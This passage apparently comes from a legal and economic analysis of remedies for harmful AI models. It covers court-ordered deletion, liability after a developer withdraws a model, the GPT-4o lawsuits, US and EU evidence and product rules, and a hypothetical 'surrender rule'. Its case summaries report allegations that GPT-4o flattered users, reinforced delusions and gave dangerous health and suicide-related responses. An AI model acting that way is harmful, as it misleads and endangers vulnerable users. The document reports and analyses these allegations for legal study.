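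Ordinary disgorgement is limited to the profit that came from the wrong, which the claimant normally has to reasonably estimate. Deletion has no such limit, and Wilf-Townsend worries that this would let people with small claims extract large settlements. Suppose a blogger's claim is worth $10,000, but the developer would also have to destroy a $300 million model if it lost. A 1% chance of losing the model would be an expected loss of $3 million, so the developer might pay the blogger hundreds of times what the claim was worth.

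FTC officials could decline to seek deletion in such a case, but private plaintiffs have no reason to hold back. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles, relying on a section of the Copyright Act that lets courts order equipment for making unlawful copies destroyed. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote.

He proposes that a court first estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. Otherwise, the court would consider whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, and compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including the effects on other people. It would also consider whether a narrower order would work, such as one requiring output filters, further training or a fee to the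 plaintiff each time the model reproduced protected material.

He draws on the law on buildings that stray over a boundary. If a landowner mistakenly builds slightly onto a neighbour's land, and removing the building would cost far more than the intrusion harms the neighbour, courts have usually let the building stand and made its owner compensate the neighbour. An innocent developer would likewise pay damages and keep its model. This is the opposite of a surrender rule, under which a developer would give up its model to limit the damages it owes.

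Kaminski objects that estimating how much value came from unlawful data would bring back the valuation problems that deletion lets regulators avoid. Wilf-Townsend expects a rough estimate to be enough in most cases, since it is clear without an exact figure that one novel contributed little to GPT-4. That argument is convincing for very large models and for narrow ones built from a single dataset. It is less convincing when a company fine-tunes a lawful general model on unlawful specialist data, because customers may be paying for the combination.

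A private plaintiff could also sell the right to enforce a deletion order. If the developer valued the model more than the plaintiff valued its destruction, it would pay the plaintiff to keep the model, much as the Roman owner in Buckland's account first had to buy back a guilty slave from the victim. Wilf-Townsend doubts that public agencies could make such bargains, since they would be selling a company permission to go on profiting from its violation.

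### The case for a harsh remedy

Some supporters of deletion see its severity as an advantage. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented in 2019 from a settlement that fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, partly because Google would keep the improvements the data had made to its algorithm. His colleague Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote that deletion should make clear to companies considering training models on illicit data that it is "not worth it."

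The legal scholar Tiffany Li argues that the risk of losing a model would make companies more careful with data, although she accepts that deletion could hurt smaller firms and discourage innovation. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters value strict enforcement partly because technology companies know much more about their own systems than regulators do.

Wilf-Townsend agrees with supporters of deletion that fines alone can be too weak. A large enough fine could in principle deter a company as effectively as deletion, but he sees no reason to expect existing penalties to be that large. A company can also keep using the model after paying a fine. But he argues that even a penalty meant to deter should bear some relation to the harm. Otherwise companies may avoid building useful models for fear of losing everything over one overlooked document.

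He has the better argument about large general-purpose models, where deletion could destroy thousands of times more value than the harm involved. The supporters' case is stronger for a company like Cambridge Analytica, which wanted the data to build the tool. In either case, deterrence is a reason to order deletion on top of what a company already owes. If deletion cancelled damages instead, a company that owed a lot could gain by deleting an outdated model.

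### When the wrong is the model's behaviour

Lee argues that regulators have used one name for two remedies. Data-based deletion takes away what a company gained by building a model unlawfully. Use-based deletion stops a model from harming people, even if the developer trained it lawfully. Nearly all the FTC's orders are data-based, but people injured by a chatbot's advice would be seeking a use-based one.

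Lee compares use-based deletion to a product recall, which depends on a pattern of dangerous defects and does not require proof that the manufacturer behaved badly. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems. Recalls of ordinary products can begin with a warning label or a minor repair, and regulators halt production and require refunds only if necessary. Because deletion skips the milder steps, Lee would reserve it for egregious offences or very serious potential harm. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives including fine-tuning and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model.

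The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had earlier discussed a "robot death penalty", which means shutting down or destroying a machine because of what it had done. In *Remedies for Robots*, they warn that courts cannot rely on remedies designed for people to change how machines behave. Shutting down a dangerous machine prevents it from hurting anyone without having to change its behaviour. But the company that built the machine responds to costs, so the shutdown is no reason to excuse the company from paying damages.

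The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends remedies for harms from social media and AI chatbots, drawing on interviews with state attorneys general's offices, plaintiffs' lawyers and others. It lists data deletion and disgorgement as ways to prevent harm, along with bans on unsafe design features, safer default settings and limits on advertising to minors. These measures all protect future users rather than people already hurt.

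Wilf-Townsend's first question would be little help in a case about a model's behaviour. If the developer obtained all its training data lawfully, none of the model's value comes from unlawful data, however dangerous the model is. A court would have to use his other questions and weigh the harm the model would probably go on causing against its usefulness. The court would also have more alternatives to deletion, because a filter might stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, whereas it cannot undo unlawful data collection. If the filter worked well enough, destroying the model would be hard to justify.

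A developer that had already withdrawn the model could argue that deletion was unnecessary, since courts should order no more than they need to remedy the harm. The plaintiff could answer that the developer might restore access after the case ended. A court could instead forbid the developer to offer the model again without permission, and compliance would be easier to check than whether the developer had destroyed every copy. Withdrawal could therefore help a developer avoid a deletion order. Because that order would concern future users, avoiding it would not affect what the developer owed to people already injured.

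Deletion is also less necessary as a substitute for compensation when a model has physically injured someone, because courts are used to calculating damages for such injuries. It is attractive in privacy cases partly because courts struggle to put a price on the misuse of personal data and often award nothing.

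## What withdrawal does to liability under present law

Under both US and EU law, a developer that withdraws a model owes the same compensation for injuries the model has already caused. Withdrawal can affect punitive damages or make an injunction harder to obtain, and it prevents claims from people the model would otherwise have injured. In California, and under new EU rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026, withdrawal can also help a victim prove that the model was defective.

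### The GPT-4o lawsuits

OpenAI changed, removed, restored and finally retired GPT-4o, and the people now suing over it say it harmed them at different points in that history. In November 2025 Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group that brings cases against technology companies, announced seven suits accusing OpenAI of releasing the model too early despite internal warnings. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI retired the model that month, but people continued to sue. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy, and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding.

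Some plaintiffs allege that the April 2025 rollback did not make the model safe. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, claims that in May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded him he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to Tech Justice Law's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, he spent over 300 hours on the service in three weeks and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. His lawyers write that the "purported rollback" did not stop what happened to him.

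Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, also after the rollback. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in June 2026, Carrier alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in eighteen months. She also alleges that OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after the rollback, including its memory of past conversations, without adequate safeguards. Carrier wants compensatory and punitive damages, and an injunction that would make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide methods and stop OpenAI from marketing GPT-4o "and subsequent models" without safety disclosures. She also asks for the deletion of models built from conversations with vulnerable users. Carrier does not mention the retirement in her complaint. It would not satisfy her demands, because they extend to later models.

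In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose a year earlier, sued OpenAI over drug advice they say he got from GPT-4o. Their demands include removing the model from consumer use, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that Nelson had used an earlier version "that is no longer available", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The model's retirement could help OpenAI resist an order to remove it, but it does not answer a claim for damages. The family's lawyers contend in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that the company's practices have not changed and that its newer ChatGPT Health product could pose similar risks.

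OpenAI appears to have made this argument only to journalists so far. In a Florida suit over a university shooting, its lawyers argued instead that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

California has also ruled out a defence that would have suited a surrender rule. Carrier cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A Roman owner could hand over a slave because the law treated the wrong as the slave's own. A developer sued in California cannot shift blame to its model in this way, though it can still deny that the model caused the injury.

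### Can a victim use the withdrawal as evidence?

Federal courts mostly keep evidence of later safety measures from the jury. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars the plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents. The second, which the committee gave more weight, is that companies might hesitate to make a product safer if plaintiffs could use the improvement against them.

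The wording does not mention motive, so a retirement that OpenAI attributed to low use could still qualify. The measure also does not have to be permanent, so a developer that rolls a model back for a week can claim the same protection as one that destroys the weights.

A court may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If OpenAI told a federal jury that nobody could have built a less flattering chatbot in 2025, the plaintiff could point to GPT-5, which OpenAI described that August as less sycophantic than GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could probably keep the comparison out of evidence by conceding that a safer design was feasible.

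Many courts do not extend the protection to the investigation behind a repair, and a developer's account of what went wrong may hurt it more than the withdrawal does. Brooks's lawyers, for example, quote OpenAI's admission that the April 2025 update weakened a training signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Many courts also decline to apply the rule when a government forced the company to act, because there was no voluntary choice to encourage.

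The rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. The committee added words in 1997 to make this clear, according to its note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Evidence of the same measure can therefore be admissible in one GPT-4o plaintiff's case but not in another's. The table includes Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, in which Lines alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions before he attempted suicide.

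| Plaintiff | Alleged harm | OpenAI's steps before the harm | OpenAI's steps after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | Suicide attempt, March 2025 | None | Removal in August 2025; retirement in February 2026 |
| Allan Brooks | Delusions, May 2025 | Rollback | Removal; retirement |
| Kristie Carrier | Daughter's death, July 2025 | Rollback | Removal; retirement |
| Stephanie Gray | Son's death, November 2025 | Rollback; removal, then restoration | Retirement |

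Rule 407 would not exclude anything in the third column. Gray's case is the most awkward for OpenAI on this point. According to Courthouse News, she wants to compel safeguards "especially" for GPT-4o, and her son died about three months after the company withdrew and restored that model. She could argue that OpenAI had a replacement running and chose to restore the older model. The rollback would not help Lines much, because the faulty April update came out after he was hurt.

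California's equivalent, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars evidence of later safety measures only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the section does not apply to strict liability. The manufacturer had switched from aluminium to iron for a gearbox after the accident, and the court let the jury hear about the change. The judges thought a mass producer would fix a dangerous part anyway, since leaving it alone would bring more lawsuits and bad publicity. In 1984 the court extended *Ault* to warnings that a manufacturer issues after an accident. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* calls *Ault* the leading case but describes the question as controversial, and the 1997 amendment extended the federal bar to strict liability claims.

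Carrier has sued in California for both strict liability and negligence. Her jury could consider OpenAI's later changes on the first claim but would have to disregard them on the second, which would be hard for jurors to do. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two juries in the same state could therefore hear different evidence about OpenAI's changes.

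*Ault*'s assumption seems right for the April 2025 rollback. OpenAI began it within days, while users were complaining in public, and it is hard to believe that a rule of evidence would have made the company wait. The rule might have more effect on what a company says about a withdrawal. Firms often retire sound products for lack of use, so a retirement explained that way is weak evidence of a defect, and a rollback explained as the correction of a fault is much stronger evidence. Candour is riskier still in Texas, where the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* lets a plaintiff use a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of that defect.

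### Duties to warn and recall

A developer that learns of a danger after release may have to warn users, even if it could not have known about the danger at launch. The usual statement of this duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but do not have to. A seller must warn when a reasonable person in its position would, which depends on four conditions:

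- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they are able to act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of a hosted chatbot can meet the second and third conditions more easily than almost any other manufacturer, because it has an account for most users and can show them a message on their screens. A developer that publishes its model's weights could post a notice on the download page, but people who have already downloaded the weights may never see it.

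Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller had begun one voluntarily. The seller must also have handled the recall unreasonably. A developer under no such order is therefore not liable under section 11 if it does nothing, but it can be liable if it starts a recall and handles it unreasonably. If a court treated a rollback as a recall, a developer that restored the old version in its own app but left business customers on the faulty one could be liable for that mistake. Lines includes a related claim, negligent undertaking, which applies when somebody takes on a task to protect others and performs it carelessly.

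California goes further than section 11. Its standard jury instructions allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product it knew was dangerous, even without a government order, if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired it.

These rules assume that the product has left the seller's hands, as a car has, but GPT-4o never left OpenAI's computers. People hurt after April 2025 may therefore not need a recall rule, since they can argue that OpenAI was negligent in continuing to supply the model. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told him to stay in his recliner despite recurring dizzy spells. In July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. The more important question in his case is whether OpenAI should still have been serving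 that model, in that form, to people asking about their health, rather than whether it owed him a recall.

After a partial withdrawal, a developer may still be liable for harm caused by the versions that stay in service. Some versions of GPT-4o remained available to business customers after February 2026. Anyone injured by those versions would have a new claim, and could cite the earlier lawsuits as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the alleged danger.

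### Injunctions after a developer has stopped

A developer that voluntarily withdraws a model can still face a request for an injunction, because it could release the model again once the case was over. In federal court, a defendant that wants the request dismissed as moot must show it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. A promise not to resume the conduct may not be enough. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had, but the Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue.

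A plaintiff whose request for an injunction survives dismissal must still show a real danger that the defendant will repeat the conduct. Under *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), a judge considers how sincerely the defendant intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped, and the nature of its past violations. California courts similarly refuse to enjoin conduct that has ended and is unlikely to recur.

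Under this test, the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o would have counted for very little, since OpenAI reversed it within days. The February 2026 retirement has lasted much longer. Nelson's parents would struggle to show that OpenAI is about to put GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, although the company has not announced that it deleted the weights. They have a better chance with demands about current products, such as stronger safeguards and a pause on ChatGPT Health.

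A California judge has made a voluntary restriction compulsory, though for one user's account and not a whole model. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it the next day after staff reviewed it. OpenAI suspended the account again on 8 April 2026, the day before she sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge still ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. If her allegations are accurate, the earlier reversal was a good reason not to rely on a second voluntary suspension.

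### Punitive damages

In the United States, withdrawal can help a developer most with punitive damages, because they depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Some states make later conduct an explicit factor. Minnesota's statute requires courts and juries to consider the defendant's attitude and conduct once it discovered the misconduct, how long the misconduct lasted, and whether the defendant concealed it. Under such a law, a developer that withdrew a harmful model within days could reasonably expect to pay less in punitive damages than one that kept it running for a year, though the compensatory award would be the same.

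California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, and Carrier alleges such disregard. A jury would consider what OpenAI's senior people knew and did before Alice died, so retiring the model seven months later cannot undo any malice it finds. At most, OpenAI could offer the retirement as a sign of its attitude. Section 1151 would stop Carrier from using it as proof of culpable conduct.

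Failing to withdraw gets no such protection, because inaction is not a safety measure. Brooks says that when he reported his experience, a support agent replied that it revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Someone harmed by the same model after that exchange could use the reply to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and kept offering the model anyway. One agent's email is weak evidence of what senior managers knew, but more reports of the same kind would strengthen the argument. Early withdrawal therefore limits a developer's exposure to punitive damages mainly by reducing the number of people the model harms after the developer knows of the danger.

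### The new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 will make recalls a formal part of the test for defects. It applies to products that a manufacturer puts on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It covers both downloaded and cloud-based software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. This settles for the EU a question that US courts still dispute. Victims do not have to prove fault, and they can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

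GPT-4o is too old to be covered by the EU's 2024 product liability directive, so Europeans it injured must rely on the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, or on other national law.

Article 7 of the new directive requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider, among other things, any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or by the company itself. A recall can therefore count towards a finding of defect, which is roughly the *Ault* position and the reverse of Rule 407. The preamble adds that a recall does not create a presumption of defect on its own. Article 7 also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one, or an update, came out later, so a European plaintiff could not win just by showing that a model's successor flattered people less.

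The list refers to safety interventions, so it presumably excludes retiring a model because of cost or low use. Developers will have a reason to give those explanations when they retire a model, and courts will have to decide whether the explanations are true.

Under EU law, a recall can add to what a manufacturer owes. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a company had warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers might fail and recommended replacing them. The EU's Court of Justice held that every pacemaker in the affected group could count as defective, without proof that a particular one was faulty, and that the manufacturer could owe the cost of the replacement surgery. The reasoning could extend to AI, since everyone who uses one version of a model uses the same weights. But the harm a model does depends heavily on the conversation, so a court might hesitate to call it defective for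 all its users.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that launched a safe model and then made it worse with an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 by making its model too flattering, could not rely on the safety of the original.

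Under the directive, a developer that can supply updates to a model counts as having control over it. This matters little for a hosted model after retirement, because nobody can use it. But the developer of a downloadable model could face a claim over a missing safety update if it stopped supporting the model while people were still running it, though not if it had issued the update and the user never installed it. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive only when it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

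Article 15 forbids member states to let national law or a contract limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. The 1985 directive had allowed countries to cap a producer's total liability for identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million, but the new one drops that option. No EU country could therefore release a developer from these claims, or cap them, in return for deleting a model unless the EU first amended the directive.

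### When the AI Act requires withdrawal

In the EU, withdrawing a dangerous system can be a legal duty. Article 20 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. A provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under the Act, withdrawing a system stops it reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it out of service for those who already have it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

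A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 20 might never have applied to GPT-4o. But Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National authorities can also order corrective action, withdrawal or recall when an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act.

A developer of a high-risk system should not rush to delete it after a serious incident. Article 73 requires the developer to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Ending access but keeping the weights would be a safer way to comply than deleting them.

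The Act itself gives injured people no right to damages, but a provider's breach of it could help them claim under the directive. A court must presume a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A provider that left a non-compliant system running could therefore make injured people's claims easier to prove.

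Withdrawing a system quickly might reduce a provider's fine for breaking the Act. Under Article 99, national authorities setting a fine must consider how far the provider cooperated to remedy the breach and what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected. The provider would still owe its victims full compensation.

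## How a surrender rule would change the decision to withdraw

If withdrawing a model cancelled the damages its developer already owed, developers would withdraw more models. This would protect the public when a developer expected to pay for only part of the harm its model was going to do. In other cases the rule would remove models worth keeping, or cancel large debts in exchange for withdrawing models that developers were about to retire anyway. It would also give developers less reason to take care before releasing a model.

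### The developer's choice

The simple economic model below is this reference's own, and its figures are invented amounts in millions of dollars. A developer learns that its AI model has been hurting people and must decide whether to keep it running. Four quantities matter:

- V is the profit the developer will make by continuing, before it pays any damages.
- L is the damages it owes for harm the AI model has already done.
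- H is the further harm to expect if the AI model keeps running.
- q is the share of H that the developer will have to pay for.

Under ordinary liability, a developer ends up with V − L − qH if it continues and −L if it withdraws. It owes L either way, so L doesn't affect the decision, and the developer continues if V is greater than qH.

Now suppose that withdrawal releases the developer from L. Withdrawing leaves it with zero, while continuing leaves it with V − L − qH. It therefore continues only if V is greater than L + qH. When V lies between qH and L + qH, the release changes its decision from continuing to withdrawing.

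Whether that is an improvement depends on H. If V is a fair measure of what the AI model is worth, the developer should keep it running when V is greater than H. A developer that pays for all future harm (q = 1) already makes this comparison under ordinary liability, so a release can only make its decisions worse. A release can help only when q is below 1, because the developer may then profit from running an AI model that does more harm than good.

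Ben-Shahar (2005) reaches the same result for ordinary liability in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*. If a manufacturer must pay for all the harm its product does, and the courts know as much about the risk as the manufacturer does, it recalls the product exactly when it should. Its liability for past harm is large but does not distort the decision, because a recall cannot change what it already owes. He also thinks critics are wrong to blame late recalls on greed, because the profit a company protects by continuing to sell reflects the product's value to its buyers.

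### Three cases

| | Harmful model | Useful model | Obsolete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from continuing (V) | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Damages for past harm (L) | 60 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Expected future harm (H) | 120 | 20 | Any amount |
| Share of H the developer pays (q) | 0.5 | 1 | Any share |
| Decision under ordinary liability | Continue, since 100 > 60 | Continue, since 100 > 20 | Continue only if qH is below 5 |
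| Decision if withdrawal releases L | Withdraw, since 100 < 120 | Withdraw, since 100 < 110 | Withdraw, since 5 < 1,000 |
| Past victims' loss from the release | 60 | 90 | 1,000 |

The argument for a surrender rule rests on the harmful model, which will do 120 of harm to earn 100. The developer keeps the model running because it expects to pay for only half the harm. If withdrawal releases the developer from what it owes past victims, it withdraws the model, and society is better off by 20. Past victims lose the 60 they were owed, while the people the model would have injured avoid 60 of harm that nobody would have compensated. These amounts cancel out, so the developer gets the entire net gain of 20.

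The release is also larger than it needs to be. The developer would give up 40 by withdrawing (its profit of 100 minus the 60 it expects to pay in future damages), so reducing its debt by any amount over 40 would persuade it to withdraw. If it had to pay for more than five sixths of future harm, it would withdraw the model without any release. Making it easier for future victims to recover damages would therefore lead to the same withdrawal without taking anything from past victims.

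Releasing the developer from its debt does damage in the case of the useful model. That model will earn 100 and do 20 of harm, which the developer will pay for. Withdrawing it costs the developer 80 in future profit but cancels a debt of 90, so the developer gains 10 while society loses a net benefit of 80. A developer could easily be in this position after fixing a fault, because the model's past harm would be large and its future harm small. If the debt were below 80, the developer would do better to pay it and keep the model running.

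The obsolete model can earn at most 5 more in profit, so its developer gives up little to escape a debt of 1,000. If future damages would have cost more than 5, the developer would have withdrawn the model anyway, and releasing it from the debt protects nobody. The developer would prefer to pay its debt only if the model could still earn more than 1,000.

To lead every developer to the right decision, a payment would have to equal the future harm the developer expects not to pay for, or (1 − q)H. This is 60 for the harmful model, which happens to equal L, but zero for the useful model, where L is 90. A full release is therefore the right size only by chance, because there is generally no reason for the damages a developer owes for past harm to match the future harm it will avoid paying for.

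### Why developers escape part of the cost

The argument for a release depends on q being low. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish two ways people who cause harm avoid paying for it. Some are never sued, and others lose in court but cannot pay the full award. Both are plausible for AI. A bereaved family may never see the conversations that preceded a death, or may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused it, and a small developer could run out of money.

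Withdrawal can also increase a developer's liability for harm already done. In Ben-Shahar's model, people treat a recall as a confession, so more of them sue, including some whose injuries had another cause. His main example is the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the 2001 recall, but close to 15,000 suits followed within a year.

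Suppose a developer would owe 30 for past harm if it kept its AI model in use but 70 if it withdrew the model, because the announcement would bring new claims. Continued use would earn the developer 50 and cause 80 of further harm, all of which it would pay for. The developer ought to withdraw the model, since the further harm exceeds the earnings. But it would lose 70 by withdrawing and 60 by continuing (30 + 80 − 50), so it would continue. If the law reduced what it owed after withdrawal from 70 to 30, it would withdraw.

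This is the best published argument for reducing liability after a withdrawal, and it is narrower than a surrender rule. Ben-Shahar's discount is meant only to offset the extra lawsuits, so that the developer owes the same for past harm whether or not it withdraws. He accepts that courts would struggle to calculate the discount and suggests simpler substitutes, such as keeping evidence of the recall from the jury or granting immunity for harm done before the company learned of the danger. That immunity would apply even if the company did not recall the product, so unlike a surrender rule it would not reward withdrawal itself. Ben-Shahar concedes that in his model consumers lose more in compensation than they gain in safety, although he expects lower prices and better products to make up for some of this loss.

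A liability discount could also encourage safety research. In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer that expects to keep selling its product regardless of what it learns has little reason to pay for a safety study. If a discount meant that a developer could afford to withdraw its model, the developer would have more reason to look for problems.

It is unclear how far withdrawal brings new lawsuits against AI developers. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and deaths (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). That was several times as many as when it retired GPT-4o, but 30 of them concerned a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The effect Ben-Shahar describes is also more likely when a developer says its model was dangerous, and OpenAI did not say that when it retired GPT-4o.

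### Care before release

A surrender rule would also affect what developers do before they release a model. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and cuts the chance of a 1,000 loss from 10% to 5%. It prevents 50 of harm on average, so a developer that must pay for the whole loss will take it. If the developer could instead settle its liability by surrendering a model worth 100, it would lose at most 100. The precaution would then save the developer only 5 on average, less than it costs, so the developer would skip it. Society would be worse off by 40 on average.

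The developer takes the precaution only if it stands to lose more than 200. Otherwise it skips the precaution, whether the harm would be 1,000 or 10,000.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after defendants who are too poor to pay what a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident like one that would cost $30,000, and so takes too little care. The person may also do something that is not worth doing at all. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (2005) also finds that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take part in risky activities too often.

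Shavell's injurers pay too little because they don't have enough money. A surrender rule would let developers underpay even when they could afford to pay in full. The problem might even be worse, because a bankrupt company loses everything it owns, whereas a developer that surrenders one AI model keeps the rest of its business.

Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because careful people owe nothing under negligence. Suppose courts would treat skipping the precaution in the example above as negligent. A developer with 100 to lose would then face a 10% chance of losing it by skipping the precaution, an average loss of 10. Taking the precaution also costs 10 and removes all liability. The developer therefore takes care if it has more than 100 to lose, compared with 200 under strict liability.

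A surrender rule could go further and deny negligent developers release from liability, as Roman law denied it to owners who could have prevented the wrong. A developer that skipped the precaution would then be exposed to the full 1,000, at an average cost of 100. Taking the precaution would cost an average of only 15, made up of 10 for the precaution itself and a 5% chance of surrendering a model worth 100, so the developer would take it. But this works only for precautions that a court can recognise, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which extra test or training method a developer should have used.

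Denying negligent developers release from liability also does not stop developers from releasing models that are too dangerous even with reasonable care. Suppose the same AI model would earn only 40 over its life. Under full liability, the precaution and the remaining risk would together cost the developer 60, so it would not release the model. Under the surrender rule, they would cost the developer only 15, so it would release the model and make 25, while society would lose 20 on average.

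Being able to withdraw a product cheaply can make its maker less careful, even if the maker still owes damages for past harm. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, models a manufacturer that can buy back a dangerous product after learning of the risk. Because it can limit the damage later, it spends less on safe design at the start. Spier still does not think buybacks should be discouraged, because they prevent injuries. In her model, a duty to warn customers after the sale gives the best overall result, even though it produces the least investment in safe design. A surrender rule would weaken care for a worse reason, because the developer would save money by leaving injured people without compensation.

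Developers would also buy less insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on losses they could never have paid. A developer that could settle a 1,000 debt by surrendering a model worth 100 would spend 90% of its premium on losses it could already escape. The government could make insurance compulsory, which Shavell considers a promising remedy if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. He warns that if insurers cannot do this, full insurance could leave an injurer with no reason to take care.

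In *Liability for robots I*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) discuss a way to give victims a fund without capping what they can recover. Owners might have to set aside a bond for each robot likely to hurt people, perhaps topped up from the robot's earnings, and the manufacturer or operator could be liable for claims larger than the bond. Under a surrender rule, by contrast, victims would bear any loss greater than the value of the machine.

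Releasing a developer from liability could help when it is close to bankruptcy. Suppose a small company has assets of 50 and owes 200 for past harm. It will lose the 50 whatever it does, so further harm costs its owners nothing, and they may keep the AI model running in the hope of a lucky success. If withdrawing the model cancelled the debt, they could keep the 50. The victims would lose the 50 they could have collected, but the shutdown might prevent much more harm than that. This does not apply to a developer that can pay its debts, because further harm would cost it money.

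### Choosing when to surrender

The three cases assume that the developer must surrender now or never. If the law let the developer surrender at any time, it would often do better to wait. The developer of the harmful model could run it for its remaining life, earn the 100, and then surrender it to escape damages for the past harm and the harm done in the meantime. It would do better this way than by withdrawing today and earning nothing, so the shutdown that justified the rule would not happen.

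A surrender rule can even be more dangerous than ordinary liability, because it can reward a developer for waiting. Suppose an AI model earns 10 a month and does 15 of harm a month, and the developer is liable for all of it. Under ordinary liability, the developer loses 5 a month and withdraws the model as soon as it learns of the harm. If it can instead surrender the model when a successor is ready a year later, it earns 120 in the meantime and leaves its victims with 180 of unpaid losses. To prevent this, the law could limit the release from liability to harm done before the developer learned of the danger, or offer the release only for a short time afterwards.

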